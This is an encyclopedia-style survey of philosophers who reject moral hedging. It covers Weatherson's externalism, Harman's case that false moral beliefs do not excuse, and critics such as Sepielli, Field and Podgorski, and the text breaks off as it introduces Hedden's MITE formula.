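# Philosophers allied with Brian Weatherson against moral hedging: Elizabeth Harman, Brian Hedden and Ittay Nissan-Rozen

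## Moral hedging and Brian Weatherson's case against it

Moral hedging is choosing an act partly because the other options would be gravely wrong if a moral theory one doubts were true. Someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine, but gives it up in case it is a serious wrong, is hedging. Andrew Sepielli (2016) points out in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* that Catholic moral theologians were arguing about hedging centuries ago. "Rigorists" held that one sins by doing anything that might be wrong, while "laxists" held that one does not sin so long as the act might be innocent. When philosophers returned to the question around the turn of this century, they mostly asked how one should hedge.

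A smaller group denies that one should hedge at all. Brian Weatherson puts this most bluntly in *Running Risks Morally* (2014), arguing that there is nothing wrong with moral recklessness as such. Three others reach similar conclusions. Elizabeth Harman argues that false moral beliefs do not excuse wrongdoing, Brian Hedden that it is hard to find a workable rule for hedging, and Ittay Nissan-Rozen that hedging conflicts with rational choice.

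### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a sum

A person faces descriptive uncertainty when she is unsure what to do because she does not know some ordinary fact, such as whether a bottle holds syrup or arsenic. She faces moral uncertainty when she does not know which moral claims are true, which can happen even if she knows all the ordinary facts. Amelia Hicks gives an example of each in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*. Someone may wonder whether shooting at a target is permissible, since somebody might be standing near it. She may also wonder whether telling a lie is permissible, since consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, might be true.

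Almost everyone agrees that descriptive uncertainty should affect conduct. A driver who runs red lights behaves badly even on the days when she hits nobody. Hedgers want to treat moral uncertainty in the same way, and the usual method is to borrow the arithmetic of betting. Take someone whose credence (her degree of belief, as a probability between 0 and 1) is 0.8 that eating meat is better than abstaining by 1 unit, and 0.2 that it is worse by 100 units. If abstaining counts as 0, the expected moral value of eating meat is each theory's value for the act, multiplied by her credence in that theory, all added up:

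0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = 0.8 − 20 = −19.2

So the hedger abstains, although she thinks it four times likelier that meat is the better choice than that it is the worse one. With stakes like these she would abstain even if her credence in the stricter theory fell to 0.01, since 0.99 − 1 is still below zero. A follower of My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on the moral theory in which one has most credence whatever the stakes on the others, would eat the meat. (The sum assumes that the 1 and the 100 measure the same thing. Hedden doubts that we can make such comparisons between theories.)

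### Carla, Martha and ProbWrong

Weatherson's broader position is normative externalism, the view that the most important standards for acts and beliefs do not depend on what the agent believes they are, or even on what her evidence suggests they are. An obvious objection is that this leaves him unable to say what is wrong with taking moral risks. He presents this objection through three people, Carla, Martha and Agnes.

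Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is pretty sure it holds sweetener, but last week she had arsenic in a similar bottle, and she is not certain that she threw it out. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded, with the usual doubts about a philosophical conclusion, that eating steak is not wrong. Both beliefs are correct. Martha is also certain that the tofu is permissible, and her only motive for ordering it would be the small chance that she is mistaken about the steak. Weatherson treats Martha's case like that of Agnes, who wants an abortion and is almost sure, again correctly, that it is permissible.

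Weatherson thinks that Carla would do something seriously wrong by pouring and that Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak. He admits that these verdicts are not intuitive as a pair. To defend them, he first asks what principle could take us from "the steak might be wrong and the tofu is certainly fine" to "Martha should not eat the steak". The simplest candidate, which he calls ProbWrong, is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other is definitely permissible.

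ProbWrong creates a problem for people who believe it. Suppose a woman is sure of ProbWrong, almost sure that she may eat meat, and sure that she may eat vegetables. By ProbWrong, anyone in her state of mind who eats meat does wrong. She knows that she is in that state of mind, so she can deduce that eating meat would be wrong for her now, and she ought to be certain of it. But she began by being almost sure of the opposite. Her only coherent options are complete certainty that eating meat is permissible and complete certainty that it is not. Weatherson says it is absurd that a person should be unable to have ordinary doubts about so hard a question.

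This refutes ProbWrong, though I doubt that many hedgers will mind losing it. The contradiction arises only if "wrong" means the same thing throughout. Ted Lockhart, whose *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) did much to revive the subject, holds that taking the moral risk is irrational, and one can be sure that an act is irrational while being unsure whether it is wrong. Sepielli distinguishes what a person should do objectively, given the true morality, from what she should do subjectively, given the probabilities. He would not accept ProbWrong anyway, because it isn't enough to know that an act might be wrong. We also need to know how wrong it might be and what can be said for it, both of which the sum above includes.

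Weatherson knows there are other principles. He challenges the similarity between Martha and Carla that makes people look for a principle, instead of refuting the principles one by one, which he compares to a game of Whack-a-Mole.

### Bruce at the gallery

Bruce is almost certain that his welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but he gives a little credence to John Stuart Mill's idea that "higher" pleasures, such as looking at great art, contribute more to a life than "lower" ones. This evening he can go to an art exhibition, which he would enjoy but learn nothing significant from, or play video games with friends, which he would enjoy more. He plays the games. In the story, his favoured theory of welfare is true, and Weatherson judges him perfectly rational. Ricky, by contrast, is baking a cake for himself, has a bottle like Carla's, and would be irrational to pour from it.

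| | Unsure about a plain fact | Unsure about what matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Own welfare at stake** | Ricky and the bottle | Bruce and the gallery |
| **Morality at stake** | Carla and the bottle | Martha and the steak |

Hedgers compare Martha with Carla, but Weatherson thinks Bruce is the better match. It is irrational to risk one's health, happiness or friendships for nothing, because welfare consists of these things. It does not follow that it is irrational to risk anything that might, for all one knows, turn out to be part of welfare. Bruce gives up some higher pleasure that he suspects might be especially important but is not. He risks nothing that actually matters to his welfare, whereas Ricky risks his life.

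How far this helps depends on how firm one's verdict on Bruce is, and the verdict is easy because the stakes are low. He is choosing between a slightly smaller pleasure and a slightly larger one, for one evening. If he instead gave a credence of 0.2 to a theory on which a life without art is wasted, and could avoid that danger by spending an occasional Sunday at the museum, plenty of people would advise him to go.

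### The charge of fetishism

Weatherson also pairs Martha with Bruce because of their motives. Bruce would get more pleasure from the games and has nothing to learn from the pictures, so if he went to the gallery, he would have to be pursuing his welfare as such, whatever it might be. Weatherson finds that perverse, because he thinks healthy people want the things that make up a good life.

The moral version of this thought comes from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Someone who cares about rightness de re cares about the things that in fact make acts right, such as honesty or the happiness of their children, while someone who cares about it de dicto wants to do what is right, whatever that is. Smith called it "a fetish or moral vice" to care about rightness de dicto and nothing else. A good person who dives into a river after a drowning child does it for the child. Martha does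 not value the cow's interests above her dinner and, in the story, has no duty to. So only a concern for morality as such could lead her to order the tofu, and Weatherson says this is the wrong sort of concern to have.

He tests the charge on a case Dan Moller devised to support moral caution. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans, and plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A is a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to investigate and picks plan A to save paperwork. His choice seems appalling. Weatherson replies that a dean has a duty to heed his committee in any event, and that we should ask what the four dissenters have noticed. If they know of some effect of plan A that Frank does not, he is taking an ordinary descriptive risk and should stop. But if everybody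 knows all the effects, and the four object only because they are Kantians and the plan fails the categorical imperative, their votes should not change his decision.

That is a fair answer to a very pure version of the case, but Weatherson's view of the less pure version helps his opponents. He says that a dean who knew what the experiments would do to people, and knew that intelligent people thought this impermissible, would show a striking lack of character if he decided based on convenience. It is hard to see why the opinion of intelligent people should matter if moral risk is irrelevant.

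Defenders of hedging also complain that "do the right thing" cannot guide someone who does not know what the right thing is. Weatherson answers that rules for hedging conflict with one another. In a choice he constructs, the option most likely to be permissible (with probability 0.6) has the lowest expected moral value (−8), so an agent following Lockhart's advice would choose it and an agent maximising expected moral value would not. Anyone who recommends one of these rules therefore holds the agent to a standard she may sincerely reject, just as the externalist does.

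### What Weatherson concedes

Weatherson allows two large exceptions to the ban on hedging. The first is for particular vices. A person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free-riding, and Weatherson has no general objection to such arguments, though he thinks they are weak in many cases. For example, it might be cowardly to eat an animal that someone else had to kill, but it probably isn't, and the cowardice would be minor if it were.

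The other exception is about souls. Someone who believes that killing is wrong because it kills a soul, thinks there is a real chance that cows have souls, and eats beef anyway is acting immorally. Her doubt is about what cows are like, so she is in Carla's position. Weatherson has no good evidence about how many of the usual worries about meat and abortion are of this kind, which he calls an empirical question. The answer makes a large difference to how widely his view applies, because he doesn't object to caution from people who hesitate to eat steak because they are unsure how much a cow can feel.

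### Is the hedger a fetishist?

Sepielli denies that Martha must care about rightness as such. If she has some credence that animal suffering matters morally, that can give her some desire not to cause it, though a weaker one than if she were certain. Uncertain beliefs motivate people in ordinary cases too, as when they drive to a shop that might be closed. Smith later wrote that how strongly a moral judgement motivates someone depends on how important the matter seems and how confident the person is. According to Sepielli, Smith saw no more fetishism in uncertain moral judgements than in certain ones.

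Weatherson has the beginnings of an answer. Adapting an example of Lara Buchak's, he describes Annie, who receives evidence that slightly raises her credence that her brother did something horrible, but who values their relationship as much as before. So a person's credences about what is valuable can change without changing what she values. But this shows only that a small credence need not affect what we value, and Weatherson would have to show that it cannot in order to establish that every hedger is guilty of fetishism.

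The concession about vices is also a problem for Weatherson. If fear of doing something cowardly is a respectable motive, then presumably so is fear of doing something tantamount to murder, and nobody would call that a minor, easily outweighed consideration.

Even if hedgers do fall back on a concern for rightness as such, they need not be like the people Smith criticised, who care about nothing else. A hedger can care directly about her friends and her children when she is confident about what morality requires, and aim at rightness only when she is not. Weatherson's considered view, which is stricter than Smith's, is that rightness as such should not be among our motives at all. He calls his defence of this view the least developed part of the paper, and he has to say that people who make sacrifices for conscience's sake are really responding to some feature of the act that they may be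 unable to name.

Sepielli's most damaging point, to my mind, is that motives bear on how much credit a person deserves but do not normally settle what the person should do. A donation made out of vanity may still be one that the donor ought to make. Yet Weatherson draws his conclusion about what Martha should do from the sort of motive she would have if she did otherwise. He might treat the bad motive as mere evidence against rules for hedging, but then those rules must be false for some other reason, which he has yet to give.

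Hicks answers the charge while accepting, for the sake of argument, a theory on which an act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that justify it. Hedgers seem to fail this test, since the fact that an act might be wrong is not what makes it wrong. Hicks replies that an obstacle to a moral end can itself give us moral reasons. If a corrupt representative stands in the way of just laws, voters have a moral reason to vote him out or, if they can't, to find a way around him. She argues that moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, one inside the agent. When the agent can't remove it and has a safe option, the uncertainty gives her a moral reason to take that option, so a hedger who takes it is responding to a genuine reason.

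An externalist will say that moral uncertainty creates no such reasons, and Hicks acknowledges that she has not fully defended them. But she does show that one can accept the theory of moral worth behind the fetishism charge and still hedge. She also explains well why the charge sounds plausible. In her examples, Anthony is wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun and "just wants to do the right thing". So does Fatima, who is deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism. Anthony is horrifying because his idea of what is right could include anything. Real hedgers are more like Fatima, whose idea of what is right has limits.

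Weatherson approves of thinking moral questions over, and says that people who do it are trying to reconcile their values and need no desire to do right as such. Sepielli answers that we ought to think harder about distributive justice, for example, *because* it is unclear which view is true, and that this applies even to people who already happen to hold the right view. Weatherson can agree that people with mistaken views would do well to think again, but he has no way to say the same of those who happen to be right.

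### Field on the two kinds of uncertainty

One can give up the fetishism argument and still feel that Martha is not much like Carla. Claire Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, tries to explain that feeling away. She starts with Frank Jackson's case of a doctor who has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure it. One of drugs A and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe B, even though she knows it is not the best drug.

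Field gives moral cases with the same structure. In one, Tanishka's patient wants his healthy leg removed because it does not feel like his own. If autonomy matters more than avoiding harm, amputating is very good, and refusing while keeping him under watch so that he does not try it himself is very bad. If avoiding harm matters more, the reverse is true. Psychiatric therapy would help a little without risking either wrong. Field thinks Tanishka should choose therapy for the same reason that the doctor should choose drug B.

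Field says Martha's steak seems innocent because little is at stake in one dinner, and because Martha has done the reading and is about as confident as anyone can reasonably be about a philosophical claim. We tolerate descriptive risks on similar terms. For example, we don't object when Amber drives to an art gallery, although she might kill someone on the way. Martha is less clearly blameless if she is choosing a lifetime of meat and dairy. Louise, who suspects that wishful thinking has shaped her opinion, looks worse than Martha, and so does Nora, who is just as confident but hasn't done the reading.

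Field gives the same treatment to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. If acting against one's moral beliefs is reckless, it seems we should blame him. Field replies that we praise Huck for responding to Jim's humanity, and we can do so even if he is at fault in some other way. She contrasts him with an invented cousin, Tuck, who frees a slave purely to spite the owner and earns no praise. Another worry is that cautious people would never have defied their society as Rosa Parks did. This worry depends on treating society's disagreement as good evidence, but a prejudiced society's disagreement is poor evidence.

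An externalist can dispute some of this. Nora's fault might just be laziness, which is open to criticism whatever one thinks of hedging. The case of a lifetime of eating meat is harder to dismiss, since little has changed there except the stakes. Still, Field's conclusion that there is no asymmetry between the two kinds of uncertainty goes further than her cases allow. They remove some reasons for treating the two differently, but they don't prove that both must count alike. Her defence of Martha also doesn't cover everyone who eats meat. In the calculation at the start of this section, where the credence in the stricter theory was 0.2 and the loss was 100, her considerations favour the tofu.

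### The 2019 book

Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, extends the view from action to belief and states it more starkly. He also considers moral cases with the same structure as Tanishka's. Bruce Russell's (2020) review of the book, also titled *Normative Externalism*, describes one in which a woman's friend wants a mid- to late-term abortion. Helping may make the woman an accomplice to something like murder, and reporting her friend may be a gross betrayal. She could play safe and do nothing. Weatherson says she should help or report, depending on which is really right, rather than play safe. He and Field therefore reach opposite verdicts on cases of the same form.

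Weatherson has changed his mind about hypocrisy. In 2014 he needed a way to criticize someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong, eats it anyway, and is lucky enough that it turns out not to be wrong. He called this person a hypocrite, whose readiness to give up on morality for a tastier lunch showed a bad character. In the book he denies that hypocrisy is a vice. France would have been better off if Robespierre had not lived up to his principles. Russell suggests that hypocrisy may be a vice only in people whose principles are good. Weatherson's new position fits better with externalism, which gives no obvious reason to care whether people live up to their own standards, but he can no longer criticize the lucky meat-eater for hypocrisy.

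Russell's main objection is the old one that Weatherson's view gives no guidance. In one example, pranksters will prank a hundred extra people unless Zania pranks Vicky herself. Weatherson says that she should do it if consequentialism is true, that she should not if a theory that forbids using people as mere means is true, and that there is nothing more to say. Russell objects that this doesn't help Zania. Weatherson again replies that rules meant to help her lead to a regress, because she can be unsure what her principles require as well as which principles are true. He is right that guidance has to end somewhere, but it need not end at the first step. Jackson's doctor gets help from a rule about risk, even though she could begin to doubt the rule.

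In *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?* (2022), Zoë Johnson King considered the further problem of what people should do if they are unsure which moral theory is true and also unsure whether that uncertainty matters morally, as anyone half persuaded by Weatherson would be.

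## Elizabeth Harman: false moral beliefs do not excuse

Elizabeth Harman argues that moral hedging commits its defenders to excusing people who do terrible things while sincerely believing they are doing right. She thinks these people are still to blame. She first defended that view in a reply to Gideon Rosen, who had argued that we can never know that anyone is blameworthy for anything.

### Rosen's slaveholder

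*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) sets out Rosen's argument, which starts from an ordinary excuse. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it to be sugar. Unless she was careless in forming this belief, she is not to blame for poisoning him. Rosen generalises that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. Beliefs are not voluntary, so she can be to blame for her ignorance only if she mismanaged her beliefs, say by failing to ask an obvious question. But mismanaging one's beliefs is itself conduct, so if she did not realise that she was doing it, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for that ignorance too. She is therefore to blame for the original wrong only if it traces back to something she did while fully aware that she should not.

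Rosen applies this to an ancient slaveholder. The slaveholder's society enslaves captives taken in war, and he knows that slavery is horrible and that he might have been captured himself. Nobody has ever suggested to him that keeping slaves is wrong, and he thinks about morality as much as most people do. Rosen thinks he is not to blame for keeping slaves.

Harman endorses some repairs to this argument. One comes from Alexander Guerrero, who pointed out that mere ignorance is a poor excuse. If Alice thinks it 50% likely that a powder is cyanide and spoons it into someone's coffee anyway, she doesn't know that she is poisoning anybody, but she is plainly to blame. So at best, it is false belief that excuses. Harman thinks that a person who does wrong while unsure whether it is wrong may likewise be to blame. This doesn't support hedging, because Harman is talking about acts that really are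 wrong, and in Weatherson's story Martha's choice of steak is not. People may also be to blame for beliefs they hold because the truth would be inconvenient.

That leaves the narrower claim that a false moral belief excuses a person who neither mismanaged his beliefs nor deceived himself. Harman thinks even this would excuse far too many people. One of her examples is a father in the 1950s who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughter. Another is a Mafia member, whom she later names Max. Max is convinced that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when his "family" needs the money, and he would be ashamed not to. He knows that others disagree and thinks they have fallen for a soft, sentimental morality.

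Harman argues that Max need not have been careless to end up with such a view, because ethics is hard, and plenty of people think seriously, listen to objections and still get it badly wrong. She thinks he would be to blame even if he were one of them.

### What Max fails to care about

Anne did not know that she was poisoning Bill or that she was doing wrong. Harman argues that Anne's ignorance of the poisoning is enough to explain why she is blameless, so her case gives us no reason to think that moral ignorance alone would excuse anyone. Max, whom Harman does not excuse, knows that he is killing an innocent man and lacks only the knowledge that it is wrong.

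This removes an argument for excusing Max but doesn't yet show that he is to blame. To show that, Harman uses Nomy Arpaly's account, on which people are blameworthy when they act as they do because they care too little, de re, about what matters morally. Max cares a good deal about morality de dicto, since he wants to do his duty, but he cares too little about the life of the shopkeeper he kills. Anne, by contrast, may care about Bill as much as she should.

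Harman extends the account to beliefs. Believing that killing is wrong because it ends an innocent life is one way of caring about that life, and believing that one may kill for money is a way of not caring enough. Max is therefore to blame for his belief as well as for the killing. Harman agrees with Rosen that it would be odd to blame Max for the killing but not for the belief behind it. However, she denies that he is guilty of the killing only because he is guilty of the belief, since his guilt for each comes from the same lack of concern.

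On these grounds, Harman (2019) argues in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* that Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for helping Jim but blame for believing that he ought to turn him in.

The account is hardest to accept for someone like the slaveholder, who would have needed extraordinary insight to see the truth. Harman doubts that such people's beliefs are justified, because anyone who knows what slavery is like has a good deal of evidence that it is wrong. If the beliefs are justified, she accepts that people can still be to blame for them, and says these people are unlucky to have become, in some respects, bad people. Her position is consistent, but it makes no allowance for how hard the truth was to find.

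### Excuses that only lessen blame

Paulina Sliwa (2020) argues in *Excuse without Exculpation* that moral ignorance might reduce blame without removing it. She thinks both sides have overlooked this possibility because they assume that an excuse removes blame altogether. But a bad migraine is a better excuse for missing a friend's party than a slight headache.

To test this, she compares people who commit the same wrong with different beliefs. Anna, a journalist, is leaving for a war zone and asks a friend she trusts whether it would be wrong to mislead her family about the trip. If the friend mistakenly tells her that it is fine, and she misleads them, she owes them an apology. If the friend correctly tells her that it is wrong, and she does it anyway, her family can feel much more betrayed. So her ignorance reduces her blame but doesn't remove it, whereas she would owe no apology at all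 if someone had slipped her a drug that made her psychotic.

Harman uses an example to argue that a false moral belief can make someone more blameworthy rather than less. Kurt sincerely believes that same-sex marriage is wrong and campaigns against it. Louis thinks gay couples should be able to marry, but campaigns against same-sex marriage for money. Mark, who cannot marry his partner as a result, can resent both men for working against him. He can also resent Kurt for thinking that Mark's relationship is worth less than other people's. Harman therefore concludes that Kurt is more blameworthy, although only Louis knows that he is doing wrong.

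Both verdicts seem right, and they are compatible. Kurt's belief is itself an insult to Mark, whereas a mistake about how much candour one owes one's parents insults nobody. If so, a false moral belief can make a wrongdoer more or less blameworthy, depending on its content. Harman is wrong that moral ignorance never excuses at all, but her argument against hedging requires only that it sometimes fails to excuse completely, which Sliwa accepts.

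Sliwa also worries about using people like Max as evidence. Psychologists have found that we are bad at setting aside what we know when we judge people who don't know it, a bias they call the curse of knowledge. Readers who blame Max may not really believe that he is sincere. In a dissertation on the psychology of moral uncertainty, Theisen found that lay people did not regard moral ignorance as an excuse. This suggests that Harman's reaction is common, but lay people are as prone to the curse of knowledge as philosophers are.

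### The argument against Uncertaintism

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the name Uncertaintism to the view that an agent's moral credences help settle how she should act. Her main argument against it is short:

1. If Uncertaintism is true, then certainty in a false moral view exculpates.
2. Certainty in a false moral view does not exculpate.
3. So Uncertaintism is false.

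Harman uses the case of Max as evidence for the second premise. The first depends on the distinction between what people objectively should do and what they subjectively should do, given their whole state of mind. In this paper, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is the cure, but it turns out to be poison. She subjectively should have given it to him, even though she objectively should not have. Harman holds that a person is blameworthy for an action only if she subjectively should not have done it, so Anne is blameless.

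Hedgers also make claims about what people subjectively should do, because their advice depends on people's credences. Max's credence in his own moral view is 1, so he has nothing to hedge against, and the expected moral value of each act is whatever his view assigns to it. Uncertaintism therefore implies that he subjectively should kill the shopkeeper. By the linking principle, he is then not to blame, which Harman thinks is absurd.

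A hedger might reply that rules for uncertain people do not apply to someone who is certain. Jay Geyer, although a critic of Harman, shows why this doesn't help. A note in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability* (Geyer 2018) imagines someone who is unsure which of several moral theories is true. All of the theories rank the same act highest, so every rule for hedging recommends it, but the act is in fact wrong.

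### Bob and Barbara

Harman also challenges hedging more directly, with an example. Bob taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter, Sue. Lately he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Bob has learned no new facts about women or cars from the speaker, but he finds the speaker's view somewhat compelling and gives it a credence of 0.1.

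Suppose that breaking the promise is a wrong of 1 unit if the speaker is mistaken, and that teaching Sue is a wrong of 100 units if he is right. The expected moral value of refusing is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and that of teaching her is 0.1 × (−100) = −10. A hedger in Bob's position would refuse, and would still refuse if the 100 were any number above 9. Harman thinks Bob obviously should teach his daughter to drive. If he refuses, he treats her worse than her brother because she is a woman, and Sue could rightly resent this even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

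Barbara, a police officer who is a poor shot, has the same credences about right and wrong. She has promised to practise today, and is 90% sure that the shooting range is empty and that she is morally required to shoot. There is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Barbara should certainly not shoot. According to Harman, this is because Barbara might kill someone, whereas Bob knows that nothing terrible will happen if Sue learns to drive.

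Harman calls her view Actualism. On this view, how a person subjectively should act usually depends on her non-moral beliefs and credences, and on what morality actually requires. The person's moral beliefs matter only when they are evidence about her non-moral situation. If an adviser with sound moral views warns Betsy of a 10% chance that pressing a certain button is gravely wrong, Betsy should not press it, because she has learned that the button may well hurt someone. If Actualism is true, we have no practical need to compare the stakes on different moral theories, a problem hedgers have worked on for years.

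Harman can also explain why caution often seems right. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90% sure it is his duty to beat slaves who disobey and 10% sure it is a terrible wrong. Everyone agrees that he should not beat them. Hedgers think this is because of his 10% doubt, but Harman says he should refrain because he knows he would be beating captive people. She is surely right, since we would still think he should refrain if he had no doubts.

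### Does hedging really let Max off?

Harman's critics mostly attack the step from "Max did as he subjectively should" to "Max is not to blame". Geyer argues that hedgers are best understood as telling people what it is rational to do, not what it is moral to do. Max could be rational, given his convictions, and still be to blame. On this reading, rules for hedging imply nothing about whether someone is excused, and Geyer thinks Harman's argument refutes only views that nobody holds.

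This reading has drawbacks. Harman introduces hedging through the thought that someone who took a large moral risk could not defend himself to his victim by saying he had believed he was in the right. Hedgers who talk only about rationality cannot use that thought, though, as Harman notes, some of them never did. They also have trouble with a man she calls Bill, who doesn't care about morality at all. We want to say that Bill should avoid grave moral risks too, but he is not obviously irrational if he ignores them.

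Andrew Sepielli also questions the link with blame. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), he asks why there should not be several kinds of subjective rightness, only some of which excuse. Harman expects a reply like this. She grants that we can ask what Bob should do if he is guided by his moral credences alone, but thinks the answer is uninteresting. She compares it to asking what someone should believe about the age of the earth if she ignores the scientists and considers only a friend's word that it is 6,000 years old.

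Sepielli answers that some of these restricted questions are worth asking. A person who is unsure what morality requires can only make her best try at it, and she needs a rule for hedging to work out what her best try would be. Actualism gives her no more guidance than Weatherson's view does.

Sepielli can also avoid telling Bob to refuse. On his version of Uncertaintism, what matters is how probable a moral claim is, which can differ from how probable the agent thinks it is. He puts the probability that women have a "proper role" that rules out driving at about zero, so he agrees with Harman that Bob should teach Sue. But Bob would put it at 10%. If Bob tries to follow Sepielli's rule, he will refuse and think he is following it correctly. So the rule gives Bob no better guidance than other hedgers' rules do, even though it gives onlookers the right verdict on him.

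Sliwa's account is also a problem for the linking principle. Goldberg investigates a fraud with great care and accuses Himmelfarb, who goes to prison. But a colleague had framed Himmelfarb. Goldberg did what he subjectively should have done, but Sliwa thinks he is partly to blame, since he owes Himmelfarb regret and help in clearing his name. If she is right, the linking principle is false, and a hedger can blame Max. But Goldberg may have these duties only because he caused the harm, and Rosen would say that a person can owe amends without being to blame.

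Some hedgers would rather change the advice than the link with blame. They could say that people should act on the moral credences that are justified for them, and that Max's certainty is not justified. Harman replies that his certainty might be justified, if everyone he had reason to trust had taught him the same thing, and that he would still be to blame. Geyer, by contrast, finds Max less culpable the more of this background we add, and suspects that we blame Max because we assume he has no good grounds for his view. Geyer's own example is Glinda, whose view about abortion is justified but mistaken. He expects us not to blame her.

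In *Ethics is Hard!* Harman raises a fair objection to this compromise. An honest mistake in reasoning about ordinary facts can excuse someone even if it leaves her with an unjustified belief, so it is unclear why only justified moral beliefs should excuse. But this objection doesn't show that Glinda is to blame, and anyone who thinks she is blameless has a reason to doubt that Harman's verdict on Max extends to every false moral view.

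### Mary's bad reasoning

Harman supports Actualism with a parallel about belief. Mary is convinced that a bad way of reasoning is good, and it leads her to a conclusion, P, that her evidence does not support. Harman says that Mary should not believe P, even when we take her whole state of mind into account, including her faith in the method. Similarly, Max's faith in his moral code does not mean that he should kill.

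George is a harder case for Harman. He reasons well to a conclusion, but someone he respects has told him that this kind of reasoning is bad, and he gives the criticism a credence of 0.1. It seems that he should become slightly less confident in his conclusion, even though the criticism is mistaken. Harman finds this plausible, but she points out that George's doubts at most affect what he should believe and do not settle it. She adds that ethics may differ from epistemology.

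That is enough to defend her rejection of Uncertaintism. It supports Actualism less well, because George is more like a person with moral doubts than Mary is, and his doubts do seem to count. One could hold that moral credences have some weight in deciding what to do without settling it.

Sepielli prefers to give two verdicts on Mary. Believing P is irrational relative to her evidence but rational relative to her view of what her evidence supports. He thinks there is no further question about what is rational overall. He objects that Harman cannot explain what is wrong with people who decide that something is the right thing to do and then fail to do it. She could reply that they are incoherent, but that this does not settle what they should do. For example, a man who resolves to kill for his family and then loses his nerve is incoherent, but we are glad that he doesn't kill.

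### The angel and the devil

Actualism has a stranger problem with people whose beliefs about ordinary facts depend on their moral beliefs. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, describes a woman called Heloise who finds an angel on her doorstep with a present. The angel knows what is good and never lies, and says that something good will happen if she opens the box. From the noise inside, Heloise can tell that it contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She is evenly divided between two theories of value:

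| | Release an azzip | Release a buzzip |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory A (true)** | +1 | −2 |
| **Theory B** | −2 | +1 |

Since the angel brings only good things, the box contains an azzip if theory A is true and a buzzip if theory B is. Heloise cannot tell which, so she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. An Actualist takes these credences and applies the true theory. The expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the Actualist concludes that she should leave it shut, even though she knows that opening it will be good.

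Now suppose a devil brings the box and truthfully promises something bad. Heloise's credences about the creatures are still 0.5 each, so an Actualist has to give her the same advice as before. Any view on which only her non-moral credences matter will be wrong about either the angel case or the devil case.

The usual formula for hedging also gives −0.5 in both cases, so it fails too. But hedgers can repair it by asking, for each theory, what the box would contain if that theory were true. The angel's box is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the devil's is worth −2. Podgorski argues that Actualists cannot make a comparable repair, because they do not use Heloise's moral credences in this way.

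Harman discusses a similar case in a note. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to press a green button. Arthur has terrible moral views, so he concludes that the button does one of several things that are in fact wrong. Actualism implies that he should not press it, even though the oracle told him he should. Harman accepts this implication and says it may seem less strange once we see that Arthur is to blame for his moral beliefs.

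She cannot say that about Heloise, who has no false moral beliefs and is merely unsure. Podgorski considers Harman's suggestion that people are never justified in being certain of a false moral view, except perhaps on someone else's word. This suggestion is too weak to help, since an Actualist would need the much stronger claim that it is never rational to be uncertain about morality.

The problem also arises without angels. If a wise friend spends every Saturday working for the worthiest cause, our guess about where to find her will depend on our moral views. Harman could allow an exception for such cases and keep her view of Bob, whose beliefs about driving do not depend on what he thinks of the speaker. But she would then have to admit that moral credences sometimes matter in their own right.

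### Harman and Weatherson

Harman and Weatherson agree that if eating meat is permissible, and Martha knows the ordinary facts about her steak, she may order it whatever her moral doubts. Harman derives this from Actualism, without Weatherson's comparison between moral risks and risks to one's own welfare.

Harman separates her argument from Smith's charge of fetishism. She argues in another note that some apparently moral concerns have no value because their objects do not matter. Bob's concern for the proper place of women is worthless because women have no such place, and it would be no better if he cared about it directly. Harman can therefore allow that it is good to want to do the right thing, as long as nobody treats that desire as an excuse. Sepielli's and Hicks's replies to the fetishism charge do not affect her argument.

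But Harman depends on her claim about blame more than Weatherson does. He also denies that moral ignorance excuses, but his externalism could survive even if moral ignorance did excuse. We excuse people only for things they should not have done, so an externalist could say that Max was blameless even though he acted wrongly by the standards that matter most. If Max were blameless, Harman's main argument would fail, and she would have to rely on Bob and Mary.

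## Brian Hedden: no workable rule for hedging, and perhaps no need for one

Harman thinks that the puzzle of comparing stakes across moral theories disappears once we stop telling people to hedge. Brian Hedden reasons in the opposite direction in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), arguing that because nobody has found a principled way to make these comparisons, we have reason to doubt that people ought to hedge. He adds, more tentatively, that we may never have needed a rule for hedging.

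### Three oughts and a formula

Suppose your friend has a headache and you give him pills from a painkiller bottle that in fact holds rat poison. Like Harman's Anne, you did what you subjectively ought to have done, but not what you objectively ought to have done. In Hedden's usage, the subjective "ought" depends on your beliefs about descriptive facts, and neither "ought" depends on your moral uncertainty. Hedden asks whether there is also a "super-subjective ought" that depends on both descriptive and moral uncertainty.

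The leading theory of it is MITE, short for "Maximize InterTheoretic Expectation". It tells people to choose the act A with the highest value of

IE(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × [ Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ) ]

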